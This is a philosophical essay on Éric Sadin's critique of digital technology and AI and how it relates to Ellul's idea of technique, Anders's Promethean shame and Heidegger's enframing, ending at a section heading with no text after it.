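# Éric Sadin's debt to Ellul, Anders and Heidegger, and his break with them

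## Éric Sadin and the French critique of technique

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has published critical books on digital technology since 2009. He describes artificial intelligence as a "radical antihumanism", meaning that the people who build it treat human beings as deficient and in need of correction by machines. He is well known in France, and Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow found that he was Silicon Valley's most outspoken and most often cited critic in the French news media. *Technocritique and its limits* (Sutherland 2025), one of the few English-language studies of his work, repeats this judgement. He also has a large following in Latin America. In February 2025, while France was hosting a world summit on AI, he started a "counter-summit" in Paris, according to L'échappée's announcement of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025).

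Long before Sadin, three other writers had argued that modern technology is more than a set of tools that people can use or set aside as they choose. Jacques Ellul claimed that technique follows its own laws, Günther Anders that people have become obsolete beside their machines, and Martin Heidegger that technology is a way of revealing the world. Commentators group Sadin with them, and he occasionally does so himself. The extent of his debt is harder to establish because he cites sparingly, and similarities between two pessimistic accounts of technology are weak evidence that one author read the other.

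### The books

Sadin first investigated new forms of control in *Surveillance globale* (2009). He has since played down surveillance, telling Ríos (2022) in an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* that digital surveillance by states is well below its peak of 2012 and 2013, the time of Edward Snowden's revelations. He came to worry more about digital systems steering people. In *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013) he argued that people have given up their power of decision to lines of code, which now administer a growing part of social life. In *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) he added that machines that gather data, analyse them in real time, pick out correlations and interpret them automatically amount to a new "regime of truth", a settled way of deciding what counts as true.

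*La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) turns to economics. It argues that Silicon Valley's business model and view of life have spread across the world, which Sadin calls silicolonization, in an economy where every gesture and relationship is a potential source of profit. In *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), he argues that people used digital systems to store, index and move information, but now expect them to state how things are, and act on the answer. He calls this authority aletheic power, after the Greek word for truth.

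The two most recent of these books deal with generative AI. *La Vie spectrale* (2023) discusses it alongside the metaverse and takes up a fear Sadin had already voiced to Ríos, that people will live more and more of their daily lives through headsets and avatars. *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) starts from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sadin argues that machines then began to take over speaking, writing and image-making, the abilities people had thought most their own, and that people let them. He told Libération (2025) that AI is the Trojan horse of our renunciation of ourselves. The book opens with a fable about nightingales who receive automata that sing in their place and happily give up practising.

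Besides these seven, Sadin published *La Société de l'anticipation* in 2011 and later a book on social networks and what he calls the "tyrant individual". He told Ríos that for the later book he reversed his perspective and looked at what constant use of digital devices does to the mind.

### La technique and technocritique

The French phrase *la technique* has no good English equivalent, which causes a good deal of confusion about Ellul. He defines it, in the English edition quoted by EBSCO, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. This definition includes a lathe, but also a filing system, an advertising campaign, a training schedule for athletes or a procedure for interviewing job applicants, if somebody has worked out the method by calculation and chosen it because it gets the most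 result for the least effort. AU Press's *The Technological System*, a chapter from a book on Ellul, divides the concept into physical technologies, organizational practices and the mindsets that go with them.

Translating *la technique* as "technology" keeps the sense of machines but tends to lose the wider meaning. Ellul's English publisher nonetheless called his book *The Technological Society*, and generations of English readers have taken it for a book about machines. Sutherland lists "technique", "technics" and "the technical" as alternatives, and adds that French writers often reserve *la technologie* for discourse about technique. Flipo (2014), however, in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique*, follows the historian Maurice Daumas in using *technologie* for roughly what English speakers call engineering, the discipline between basic science and the technician's practice. It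 is therefore worth checking each time whether a French author who attacks *la technique* means tools, engineering or the pursuit of efficiency as such.

*Technocritique* is an even looser term. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, an engineer and philosopher, popularized it in 1975 as the name of a book series he edited for the Paris publisher Seuil. According to Sutherland, it now covers many thinkers, going back to the eighteenth century, who share only a doubt that technical change is progress. The French also apply it to Americans such as Neil Postman and Shoshana Zuboff, though most people still associate it with Ellul. The Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* has called Sadin the king of the technocritics. This describes his work fairly but doesn't show who influenced him, because the term applies to anyone who writes a sceptical book about computers.

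### Heidegger, Anders and Ellul

Heidegger (1889–1976) was the eldest of the three. He made his name with *Being and Time* in 1927, joined the Nazi party, and served as rector of the University of Freiburg for about ten months from April 1933. His main text on technology is *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture he gave in 1953 and published in 1954. He argued in it that the essence of technology is not itself technical. He thought the modern age was distinguished by a way of revealing things, which he called enframing (*Gestell*), in which everything, including people, appears as stock to order and use.

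Anders (1902–1992), whose real name was Günther Stern, attended Heidegger's classes. According to the biographical essay *Günther Anders*, on the site À contretemps, he took his doctorate under Edmund Husserl in 1924 and then fell for three or four years under what he later called Heidegger's demonic spell. Anders, a Jew and an antifascist, fled to Paris in March 1933 and moved in 1936 to the United States, where he washed dishes and worked in factories. In 1948 he published an attack, in English, on the "pseudo-concreteness" of Heidegger's philosophy. He objected that the practical world of *Being and Time* is that of a small shoemaker at one with his tool, with no machines and no division of labour. Heidegger had claimed to describe everyday life but left out the factory, which Anders put at the centre of his own main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Man*),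 published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980. Its best-known idea is Promethean shame, the inferiority people feel before the perfection of things they have made. A French translation appeared only in 2002, seven years before *Surveillance globale*.

Ellul (1912–1994) was a historian and sociologist from the Gironde, in south-western France, and a Protestant who also wrote theology. The journalist Ranc (2020) counts some sixty books, on anarchism, propaganda and revolution as well as technique, and notes that they had a cool reception in France. His founding work on technique, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, appeared in 1954. He returned to the subject in *Le Système technicien* (1977) and *Le Bluff technologique* (1988), and Flipo warns that his views changed considerably between the three. His thinking had its roots in personalism, among the French "non-conformists" of the 1930s, where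 Bernard Charbonneau was his companion.

Ellul's book and Heidegger's essay appeared in the same year, in different languages and from different traditions, so their likeness is hard to explain by one man having read the other. À contretemps quotes a 1959 passage in which Heidegger writes that the powers of technical apparatus have long outgrown human will and control, and remarks that Ellul could have written it five years earlier with little change. Comunale (2025), in *Tecnica, megamacchina e natura ibrida dell'uomo*, finds a similar agreement between Ellul and Anders, who both diagnose technique as an autonomous order that encloses human life. Comunale calls this convergence, which seems apt. The only personal tie on record among the three men is between Anders and Heidegger, and it ended in hostility.

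Critics of technique are often all treated as Heideggerians, and in France the label is used polemically. The argument is that Heidegger was a Nazi and critics of technique sound like him, so they are Nazis in the making. Flipo names the philosopher Luc Ferry as the best-known author to have defended this charge. Flipo replies that these writers object to the modern form of technique, not to technique as such. He argues that Heidegger could hardly have condemned technique itself, since *Being and Time* counts the use of things as instruments among the basic structures of human existence. He also points out that Ellul regarded the technical system as a recent invention and blamed its autonomy on people who worship technique, rather than on the impersonal destiny found in caricatures of Heidegger. According to Flipo, critics who do draw on Heidegger mostly want a vocabulary for questioning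 a certain kind of rationality, and few follow him into his late, poetic thinking, which offers no politics.

Flipo is writing a defence, and "not simply followers" leaves room for plenty of borrowing. He himself says that the critics' themes are closely linked to Heidegger's, and he passes quickly over Anders, who attended Heidegger's lectures as well as sharing his vocabulary. But the caution is sound, and it applies to Sadin with some force, because a writer can talk about unconcealment without holding Heidegger's views on much else.

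### What Sadin cites

Sadin is an essayist, and his references are thin. In *Sadin, Éric, La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, a review of the Spanish translation of the 2018 book, Óscar Díaz Rodríguez (2020) found the bibliography short, overwhelmingly French and often journalistic. He also regretted that Sadin avoided engaging with some of the leading authors in the field. If that is right, Sadin's failure to mention an author is weak evidence that he has not read them, and the few names he does give deserve attention.

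Sadin acknowledges his debt to Ellul more plainly than his debts to Anders and Heidegger. His 2018 title, *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, adapts that of Ellul's 1954 book, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*. *L'enjeu du siècle* means the stake, or the wager, of the century, and a French reader who knows Ellul will recognize the claim that AI is now what technique was then. Many of Sadin's foreign readers may miss it because the translated titles of Ellul's book omit the phrase. The book is *The Technological Society* in English and *La edad de la técnica* in Spanish, the language in which Sadin has one of his largest followings.

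Andrada-Zurita (2023), in *Sadin, E. La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, reports that the book's introduction also alludes to Ellul's work of 1954 and Anders's of 1956. She mentions this while explaining how far technique has changed since they wrote, and quotes Sadin's statement that technique as a "relatively autonomous" field has disappeared. Díaz Rodríguez, who calls the two men pioneers of Sadin's theses, reports the same contrast. Sadin therefore seems to acknowledge his predecessors while disagreeing with them, so the title cannot be read as a simple endorsement of Ellul.

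The firmest evidence of Sadin's debt is a footnoted quotation from Ellul in the introduction to *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (published in Spanish in *El desierto de nosotros mismos*; Sadin, 2026). Sadin credits Ellul with having detected the beginnings of the present process in 1954, and quotes his description of the technical phenomenon as the concern of the great majority of people today to find the absolutely most effective method in everything they do. This wording differs slightly from the definition in the English edition of Ellul's book, because it stresses a preoccupation rather than a body of methods. That emphasis suits Sadin's argument that a passion for usefulness made people give up their own abilities in exchange for comfort. Sadin gives Ellul one sentence and says more about William Morris and Jean Baudrillard in the book's first fifteen pages. He also refers there to Marx, Roland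 Barthes, Herbert Marcuse and Peter Sloterdijk, but does not mention Anders or Heidegger.

Commentators claim a larger debt than these traces show. Ríos introduced Sadin to his readers as a "spiritual heir" of Ellul and then used Ellul's title in a question to him. Sadin replied with some remarks on populism and did not discuss Ellul. Little follows from this, since they were discussing a different book. Sutherland's claim is more substantial. He writes of Ellul's "decisive influence" and holds that Sadin's whole framework for judging digital culture relies principally on Ellul's notion of technique. Apart from the title, his evidence is a close match between the two men's descriptions of an all-embracing and inhuman logic of efficiency. The match is striking, but resemblance alone does not establish influence. The documents show that Sadin knows Ellul's founding book, took its title and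 thinks its definition worth quoting. The larger claim depends on a comparison of the arguments.

There is less evidence of a debt to Anders. It includes the allusion in the 2018 introduction and a shared publisher, L'échappée, which has published five of Sadin's books. L'échappée issued a French edition of Anders's antifascist novel *La Catacombe de Molussie* in 2021, too late to have shaped Sadin's books of the 2010s. Sutherland calls Sadin's account of human inadequacy an echo of Anders's Promethean shame, and points out that Sadin thinks the feeling has given way to something more cheerful.

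Sadin's debt to Heidegger is tacit. Sutherland finds direct references to Heidegger surprisingly rare, given how much of Sadin's vocabulary is his. Sadin uses the Greek word *aletheia* to mean unveiling (*dévoilement*), the reading Heidegger made famous, and Sutherland calls the allusion unmistakable. Sadin could have taken the idea from the Greeks directly, and in Andrada-Zurita's summary he credits the ancient philosophers with it, but a French philosopher of his generation writing about technology would probably know Heidegger's use of the term. He certainly knew of Heidegger by 2009, when he listed him in *Surveillance globale*, together with Plato, Rousseau and Guy Debord, among those who tell naive stories about a pure human core that history has corrupted and that people must recover. Sutherland adds that Sadin's later books make the same appeal.

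## What drives technology, for Ellul and for Sadin

Ellul and Sadin both describe a logic of efficiency that spreads into every part of life, but they disagree about what drives it. Ellul thought that technique, the search for the most efficient method in every activity, largely propels itself. Sadin accepts that technique had some independence when Ellul wrote, but holds that business has since taken it over.

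### How technique comes to follow its own laws

Ellul begins with how people choose methods. When they compare methods by their results, one usually comes out ahead, and those who stick with another lose ground. He calls this the automatism of technical choice, since the comparison leaves little for anyone to decide. Farming is one of his examples. Elwell (2026) explains in *Technique and Control* that machines, pesticides and commercial seed favour large holdings, so land passes into fewer hands and peasants who farmed by custom leave for the cities or emigrate, even if nobody has persuaded them that their customs were wrong.

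Each technique then creates a need for others. Car makers needed mass production, new materials and better logistics, and once the cars were on the road, congestion and pollution had to be dealt with by further techniques. A technique's failures therefore lead to more techniques, as its successes do. Ellul called this self-augmentation, and he stated as a law that technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible. According to Elwell, he wondered whether machines waste more effort and capital than they save, and he thought that the sheer power of production had driven technical development, whatever its economic merits.

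The techniques also link into a system. In *The Technological System* (1980), the English translation of *Le Système technicien*, Ellul borrows Georges Seurat's comparison of old and new factories. An old factory had separate workshops with stocks of parts between them, so a fault in one group of machines didn't spread to the next. Machines then grew larger, because one new machine cost less than two old ones and produced as much. Each of the biggest machines carried out a whole stage of production and needed a continuous flow of material, so the separate workshops and stocks disappeared. Information now had to travel automatically between the stages, which required a computer. The managers had wanted cheaper output, and the decisions they made along the way led to the need for a computer.

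Finally, the rest of society adapts. Ellul writes that technique has made a world "which obeys its own laws", and he claims that technique is autonomous first of all in relation to the economy and politics. In his account of economic planning, a government that plans production must soon also plan housing, education and roads. Stopping short would be like building the most efficient car possible and driving it on muddy wagon tracks. The government must also use subsidies, fines and tax breaks to bring people into line with the plan. Communist and capitalist governments both did this, so Ellul concluded that doctrine made little difference. He made a similar argument about morals. The essay *Technological Pessimism* gives his example of Iran under the Shah, where western technique eroded religious custom and replaced it with efficiency and material comfort.

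Ellul didn't believe that machines have a will, although that phrase makes it sound as if they do. In *The Technological System* he mocks authors who write about technology as though people, politics and the economy did not exist, and he insists that no technology "can develop outside a given economic, political, intellectual context". His thesis is better understood as the claim that technique needs institutions, but that when the two conflict, the institutions usually change.

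### Why Ellul replaced capital with technique

Ellul reached this view by way of Marx. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul (2004) recalls learning from his political activity and his reading of Marx that many of Marx's predictions about capitalism had failed. The capitalist world was more resilient than Marx or Lenin had allowed. Much of the bourgeoisie Marx described had disappeared, especially those who lived idly on a private income. If the owning class could change that much while technical growth continued, ownership seemed less likely to be the cause of that growth.

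Ellul also thought that Marx had focused too narrowly. In Elwell's account, Marx concentrated on factories, transport and commerce, while technique also shapes the state, the professions and private life. Ellul held that technical development had been the driving force of the economy only since about 1830. Using an argument from Keynes, he added that capitalism depends on technique to survive, because a capitalist economy must keep growing, and once population growth and new territories run out, only technical progress can sustain that growth.

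Ellul's main test case was the concentration of industry. He attributed it to machines rather than, as a Marxist would, to the accumulation of capital. Machines had become so expensive, and needed replacing so often, that only very large companies could afford them, recover their waste and employ the necessary experts. He cited figures showing that in 1939, 0.1% of American enterprises held 52% of industrial capital. He also pointed out that the American and French governments often opposed concentration but then allowed mergers because they believed in economies of scale.

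Ellul wrote in *The Technological System* that as soon as anyone separates technique from the economy, Marxists call it a diversion from revolution. Rocard had argued in *Le Monde* in 1970 that capitalism prevents the full use of discoveries, and Ellul replied by asking why the system then worked rather well in Japan and West Germany. This is a fair answer to Rocard, but it only shows that capitalism can make good use of technique. Ellul needs to show something closer to the claim that technique would have grown in the same way without capitalism. His evidence from communist planning is more useful here, because it at least comes from a system without private owners.

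### What Sadin keeps, and where he breaks away

Sadin keeps Ellul's idea that one logic spreads to every field. Sutherland quotes Sadin on a "universal technical principle" whose aim is the faultless management of almost all sectors of society. Like Ellul, Sadin also denies that tools are neutral. According to Arroyo's *Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad* (2025), Sadin argues in his 2018 book that the effects of technique no longer depend on what its users intend, because technique now supports ways of organizing society by efficiency.

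Sadin's reason for denying that technology is neutral differs from Ellul's. For Ellul, a kind owner and a greedy one would get much the same effects from a technique, because both would apply the test of efficiency. Sadin thinks that somebody put harmful purposes into these technologies. Díaz Rodríguez summarizes his view as being that the perverse ends are present from the origin, and that the technologies' ultimate aim is to direct human action.

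Sadin breaks with Ellul when he claims that autonomous technique has ended, and Arroyo supplies the argument leading up to that claim. Sadin says technique used to be an external force that seduced or coerced people only in certain parts of daily life. Digital technology has since crossed three thresholds. It can enter every part of life, it can steer conduct in general, and technique has disappeared as a "relatively autonomous field", giving way to "a technoscientific world turned into fiefs by economic powers".

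The word "relatively" matters because it allows Sadin to claim that something changed after Ellul wrote, without calling Ellul wrong about 1954. Sadin also has a political reason to make this claim. Sutherland quotes him defying the idea that AI belongs to a "virtuous and inevitable trajectory" that everyone must follow. Ellul called technical growth irreversible as a warning, but Silicon Valley's promoters use inevitability as a selling point, so an author who wants to oppose them has good reason to insist that particular people are making decisions. *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (Pizarro Contreras, 2021) treats this as an important step in Sadin's philosophy. Sadin no longer treats technique as a separate entity, as Ellul does and as engineers who don't consider the human consequences of their work do even more.

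Ellul already knew that technique and business were entangled. He described corporations and the state as increasingly intertwined, and his figure for the concentration of industrial capital dates from 1939. If ownership by large companies were enough to end the autonomy of technique, that autonomy would have ended before he published his book. Sadin therefore has to show that economic interests now decide what gets built and what it is for, which goes further than a merger with technique. He makes most of this case in *La Silicolonisation du monde*.

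### Silicolonization and technoliberalism

Silicolonization, the worldwide spread of Silicon Valley's model, happens without military occupation. Pizarro Contreras describes how advocates in industry, universities and think tanks recommend the model, while politicians try to build valleys of their own, with digital "ecosystems" and start-up incubators. The model's success also makes it plausible. By 2018, in a passage Sutherland quotes, Sadin was writing of an "implacable alliance" of industrial and economic powers, political leaders, much of the academic and scientific world, and assorted interest groups.

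Sadin's history of the model leaves much more room for accident than Ellul's account does. As Pizarro Contreras retells it, the story begins in 1960s San Francisco, with the hippies of the Summer of Love and a university system that its president, Clark Kerr, wanted to turn into a "knowledge industry". When the counterculture fell apart, its wish for freedom was carried into mathematics and computing, where it became the idea of individual emancipation through the personal computer. An internet economy followed in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the demand for national security helped to make Google, then a young company, a collector of communications data on a huge scale. The smartphone of 2007 opened the economy of apps and data. Different events could have produced a different industry, and Pizarro Contreras says outright that for Sadin this form of technique is far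 from necessary.

Sadin calls the resulting economy technoliberalism, in which companies seek profit by attaching digital systems to every moment of life. Arroyo explains it as a merger of neoliberalism and digital technology, with AI acting as an automated version of the market's invisible hand. The companies sell guidance. A phone records where its owner goes and what she looks at, software works out what she may want next, and an app offers a route, a film or a cheap flight. The company earns a commission, a subscription or an advertiser's fee, and uses her response to improve the next offer. It therefore has a financial reason to be present at as many moments of the day as possible. Sadin says commerce used to stand at some distance from people and has now become a sort of natural atmosphere around them.

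According to Pizarro Contreras, Sadin regards the start-up as a predator that looks like a cute little animal at birth, creates few jobs, and will try to crush its competitors as it grows. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, Sadin also describes harm to the warehouse staff, couriers, drivers and call-centre workers who keep the system running, and to the click workers of the global South, whose pay is among the lowest imaginable.

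### The 2025 book and the loss of human abilities

*Le Désert de nous-mêmes* places the origin of this two centuries earlier. Sadin now sees two movements that fed each other. One is utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill's doctrine that what benefits the greatest number is best. He thinks it became a constant search for the largest gain and the smallest loss, and that industry and mass commerce made this the normal outlook from the mid-nineteenth century. This is a harsh reading of Mill, who also argued at length that people should cultivate their faculties.

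Sadin calls the other movement dispossession. A craftsman used his mind, his hands and his tools on many different tasks. The steam engine and large-scale production turned him into an attendant of machines. Sadin would rename the Industrial Revolution "the first era of the dispossession of the masses". Marx described part of this as alienation, in which workers no longer recognize themselves in their work or its results. Sadin gives more credit to William Morris, who defended craft as a way for people to develop their talents together.

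On this account, workers in the twentieth century accepted the loss of their abilities in return for better housing, higher wages and paid holidays. By 1964 Herbert Marcuse was describing people absorbed in satisfying mostly trivial needs that advertising had encouraged. Easy credit and the economic liberalism of the 1980s strengthened the desire to satisfy them. The internet then kept people in front of screens, much as television had, and around the beginning of the 2010s the smartphone completed what Sadin calls the tech industry's total domination of life.

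Capital appears at every stage of this history, but Sadin now gives it less weight as an explanation. He rejects the familiar story that the internet promised emancipation until private companies spoiled it. He complains that this story lets people imagine they would be living in nearly the best of worlds if the big technology companies had not gained their monopolies. This complaint is surprising after his *La Silicolonisation du monde*, unless he has come to think that the companies exploited a process much older than themselves.

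Sadin writes that Morris could not yet see that when people begin to give up some of their attributes, the process becomes irreversible, except at the margins, through the fierce will of a few individuals or groups. Ellul's claim of irreversibility was about methods, because a society doesn't return to a less efficient one. Sadin's is about the people who used the older methods and have lost the skill. The two claims support each other, and neither requires a capitalist, since a skill that nobody practises also disappears when the state owns the machine.

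Sadin's language has also moved closer to Ellul's. He told Libération that for two centuries "la technique" has taken over material and, later, cognitive operations, and that it has now started on creative ones. Ellul also made technique the subject of his sentences, though the grammar of an interview is weak evidence. Sébastien Navarro raises a similar possibility in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* (À contretemps, 2026). Sadin says that AI is becoming a "total power" that belongs to no known order, and Navarro asks whether it might be the order of technique come to a morbid maturity. I would make the weaker claim that Sadin has revived Ellul's idea that technique is irreversible, without saying that he has also revived Ellul's idea that it is autonomous.

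The evidence for irreversibility is thin. Sadin says history confirms it again and again, but the history he presents consists almost entirely of losses. He dismisses the exceptions as marginal in advance, so it is difficult to see what could count against the claim.

### Do competing companies share a purpose?

Sutherland makes the most damaging objection to Sadin's economic account. Technology companies compete, often cynically, for profits and monopolies, and he finds it hard to see how their rivalry could express a universal principle. He also doubts that firms, politicians and scientists are working together for the "rapid eradication" of the principles on which society rests, because too much of what happened was chance. He finds it remarkable that Sadin, who has such contempt for the industry's rhetoric, so readily believes its boasts. Arroyo has a related worry that the order Sadin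 presents as universal can have unexpected results in societies with very different traditions.

Sutherland traces the idea of a single logic to Ellul, and I think this explains how the difficulty arose. For Ellul, nobody has to want the system, because it grows out of the separate choices of factory managers, economists and planners, who each look for the best method in their own field. Sadin keeps the single logic but attributes it to identifiable people, so it starts to look like an intention they all share.

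Sadin could reply that rivals often produce a common result without a common plan. If one company earns money by recommending films, routes and purchases, its competitors have to do the same or lose customers, and each will look for moments of the day that the others have not yet reached. Together they may create an economy that guides conduct almost everywhere, even though each company is trying to defeat the others. Sadin's work contains the elements of this reply. Díaz Rodríguez and Andrada-Zurita both summarize his remarks on the end of autonomous technique as describing a market of opposing actors, and the word "fiefs" suggests rival lords. Pizarro Contreras comes closer to stating the reply, though he is partly giving his own view. He observes that technique often follows no conscious programme or long-term strategy, and that solutions to narrow problems add up over time to effects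 that nobody expected.

The reply answers the charge that competition rules out a common direction, but it doesn't justify Sadin's talk of an "implacable alliance", which he would do better to drop. It also doesn't answer the complaint about boasts. Competition may explain why every company tries to steer its customers, but not whether the steering works as well as the companies boast. Press articles can't settle that question, and Andrada-Zurita says the 2018 book relies mainly on them.

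It also makes Sadin's theory look more like Ellul's, because both now describe a process that no participant controls. They still differ over which methods survive. Ellul thinks the efficient ones do and Sadin thinks the profitable ones do, and a method can be one without being the other. Ellul expected profitability to decline as companies grew. Elwell counters with a 2019 study by Gustavo Grullon and colleagues, who found that concentration in American industries had risen significantly since the late 1990s and that the most concentrated industries had higher profit margins. They attributed the higher margins to market power, not efficiency. The study covers industry in general, so it doesn't prove Sadin's case about Silicon Valley, but it is the sort of evidence he needs. Capital seems to explain something about Ellul's own main example that technique does not.

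### What each diagnosis implies

If the pursuit of profit drives digital technology, it should matter who owns the companies and how the law lets them make money. A public service that recommended routes or films would have no reason to keep users looking at the screen, and a government could ban the sale of personal data. If Ellul is right, these measures would change little. The service's managers would still look for the most efficient method, as communist planners did, and the government would relax its rules when they got in the way of efficiency, as it did with mergers.

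Sadin's demands fit neither diagnosis neatly. Díaz Rodríguez notes with some alarm that in 2018 Sadin called for legislation to prohibit these systems. In the 2025 book, Sadin regrets that political leaders did not call for an outright ban on generative AI when it appeared, and one chapter is titled "The great illusion of regulation". If he objected mainly to the owners, a ban would not be the obvious remedy. It makes more sense if the machine does harm by taking over a human ability, whoever owns it, and on that point he is close to Ellul. But he also assumes that a parliament could still prohibit the technology, which Ellul's account gives little reason to expect. Profit could explain why AI spreads so fast, and the loss of abilities could explain why its spread is harmful, so the two parts of his argument are compatible. But if Sadin is right that those abilities don't come back, a law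 could prevent further losses while doing very little for people who have already stopped writing.

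## How machines gain authority over truth, for Heidegger and for Sadin

Sadin's economic argument explains why companies want to guide people throughout the day, but not why people accept the guidance as true. He attributes this to aletheic power, the authority of digital systems over what people accept as true. The term comes from *aletheia*, the Greek word around which Heidegger built his account of technology, though Sadin uses it in a rather different sense.

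### Heidegger on revealing

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts as correct two definitions that few people would dispute, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He thinks they hold even for jet aircraft and power plants. But he argues that a statement can be correct about a thing without revealing its essence, and he calls an insight "true" only if it does reveal that essence. He thinks people who see technology only as a means will only ask how to master it.

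He then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so he turns to Aristotle's four causes, with a silver chalice as his example. The chalice owes its existence to the silver, its shape, the sacrificial rite it is meant for and the silversmith. People today tend to count only the silversmith as the cause, because he makes the chalice. Heidegger claims that the Greeks thought of all four as jointly letting the chalice come into view, much as a blossom does when it opens. The Greek word for this emergence from hiding is *aletheia*, or unconcealment. The Romans translated it as *veritas*, and people today usually use "truth" to mean that an idea is correct. Craft, *techne*, was one way of bringing things out of concealment, since a shipbuilder has to picture the finished ship before he can build it. For Heidegger, technology is therefore a way of revealing things as something or other.

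Modern technology also reveals things, but it does so by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores none of its energy. A mining company treats a tract of land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal so that its heat is available whenever a factory needs steam. Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which uses the river's pressure to turn turbines and feed a network of cables. Within that arrangement the Rhine is a supplier of water power, whereas the old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years without changing what the river was. He contrasts this Rhine with the one in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn of that name, and says it remains a river in a landscape only as a sight for tour groups sent by the vacation industry. Everything now stands ready for use, as what he calls standing-reserve, or stock. Even an airliner on a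 runway is stock, because it is there to make transport possible.

Heidegger uses "enframing" to name a way of revealing in which the world appears as something to order, rather than to name any machine. People do the ordering, but nobody decided that the world should appear this way, and he writes that unconcealment is "never a human handiwork". He also thinks enframing is older than modern machines, because seventeenth-century physics already approached nature as a set of forces to calculate in advance. Physics, he says, can never give up the requirement that nature remain "orderable as a system of information".

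Heidegger worries less about lethal machines than about people coming to count as stock themselves, as talk of "human resources" already suggested to him, while they imagine that they are lords of the earth. Ordering also drives out other ways of revealing, including the poet's and the craftsman's, and hides that it is only one way among several. Accurate results make this harder to notice, because nothing seems to be missing. One can fairly object that Heidegger himself could still respond to the Rhine of Hölderlin's hymn, so ordering had not closed off the alternative for him. He would partly agree, since he denies that enframing is a fate that compels anyone and hopes that art may open another way. But he gives no way to tell how far ordering has displaced the alternatives, so his claim is hard to test.

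### How a result becomes an order

Sadin begins with devices. The regime of truth he described in 2015 has four operations, and the navigation app Waze shows how they work together. He used this example in an interview republished by the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) from the newspaper *Página/12*. Phones send data on the location and speed of cars. Software analyses the data while the cars are still on the road, finds patterns associated with delays, and interprets them as a traffic jam to avoid. The driver sees only the recommended route and usually takes it.

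His 2018 book is mainly about that last step. Sadin writes, in Sutherland's translation, that digital systems can now state "the supposedly exact state of things" without delay, and that their results have "a truth value insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated". In the IHU interview he compares this with religious dogma, which believers must obey as well as accept. Speed adds to the systems' authority, because a driver who stopped to check a suggested route would lose the time it saves her. Sadin complains that the systems discredit the time people need to examine anything for themselves.

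In an interview with Kukso (2020) for the newspaper *La Nación*, Sadin distinguished three levels of pressure to comply. The pressure is mild when a fitness app suggests a dietary supplement, prescriptive in recruitment, and coercive in workplaces where systems dictate workers' movements. He told *Página/12* that bank lending and insurance pricing were also prescriptive uses, gave Amazon as an example of coercion, and said that no earlier technology had the power to command. That last claim is an exaggeration, because factory bells and traffic lights also command people. Commands that come with an assessment of a particular person or situation are newer, and the assessment makes them look like findings.

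### The automated job interview

Cortes (2020) opened her *El País* interview with Sadin by retelling an episode that, she says, he uses to introduce the 2018 book. A woman applies for a job through a platform called Pymetrics. On her phone she does tasks such as tapping the screen when a red dot appears, singing a tune or spelling out the alphabet without stumbling. An animated penguin asks the questions, and she neither sees nor hears a human. Soon afterwards a message tells her she is not fit for the next stage.

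The platform works from her responses to these tasks. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Pymetrics*, describes 20 minutes of games that assess candidates' "inherent cognitive and emotional make-up" in place of their CVs and predict where they will perform best. The traits measured include risk tolerance and response speed, according to La Nación (2021). The employer is supposed to learn something about the woman that her CV doesn't show and that she may not know herself. This is very close to Sadin's description of systems that reveal what people were unaware of. The verdict includes both a prediction that she would do less well in the job than others and a decision not to see her.

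Sadin objects that a candidate may stammer, which need not make her any worse at the job, or answer slowly because she thinks before she speaks. La Nación reports that candidates who pass go on to an interview with a human recruiter, so those who fail, who have the most reason to question the test, never reach anyone who could listen. The employer can't easily correct the test either, because it sees how the people it hired perform but not how the rejected ones would have done. Outsiders can argue about the system in general, though their arguments do little for an individual candidate with a stammer. One critic told Fortune (2019) that software trained on biased hiring decisions was unlikely to do much better without painstaking testing. Frida Polli, Pymetrics's founder, argued that developers have to build algorithms that reduce bias, and that rejecting the technology would mean losing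 its benefits along with its faults.

The case also exposes a weakness in Sadin's explanation. He told Cortes that the employee bows to the truth the machine states. But according to Pymetrics figures quoted by Fortune, Unilever used the platform to assess more than 280,000 applications in 68 countries and cut its hiring time by 75%. A company with that many applicants has good reason to act on a score even if its managers think it is rough. Applicants have to accept the result whether or not anyone believes it, because the employer controls the job, though the score may make the employer's decision look neutral.

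### Where the two accounts part

A Heideggerian objection would start from the woman's appearance in the interview as a human resource, a set of capacities to match with a post. Even a perfectly accurate test would not change that. Sadin's examples of the stammer and the slow answer concern errors, which a developer could address with a better test. But better engineering would not answer his other objection. He told Cortes that work consists of several people with different opinions finding solutions together, and that organization by algorithm leaves no room for disagreement.

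Heidegger and Sadin also disagree about who is responsible for machines' authority. Heidegger noticed commercial interests. In his example, a forester walks the same path his grandfather did, but now takes orders from a profit-seeking timber industry. The timber becomes paper for newspapers and magazines, which deliver "a set configuration of opinion" on demand. Most of that passage fits Sadin's view. For Heidegger, though, the timber industry is responding to a way of revealing that it didn't make, and human activity can never directly counter the danger. Sadin thinks companies built this authority for gain, so people can refuse it. He told Kukso that the more people are expected to give up their power to act, the more they must act.

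Heidegger and Sadin differ most over truth. Arroyo explains that "the true", in Sadin's account of what the machines offer, means the certain, the precise and the correct. Heidegger wanted to get back beyond this modern sense of truth, so Sadin has applied the Greek word to what Heidegger distinguished from it. Sadin is describing what the systems' promoters claim, though, and he puts some distance between himself and the claim with the word "supposedly". Flipo's summary of Heidegger could bring the two closer. In it, science has become a set of exact truths about things, and these truths are mistaken for absolute ones. Sadin's machines could be a further case of that mistake.

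### Whether Sadin needs Heidegger

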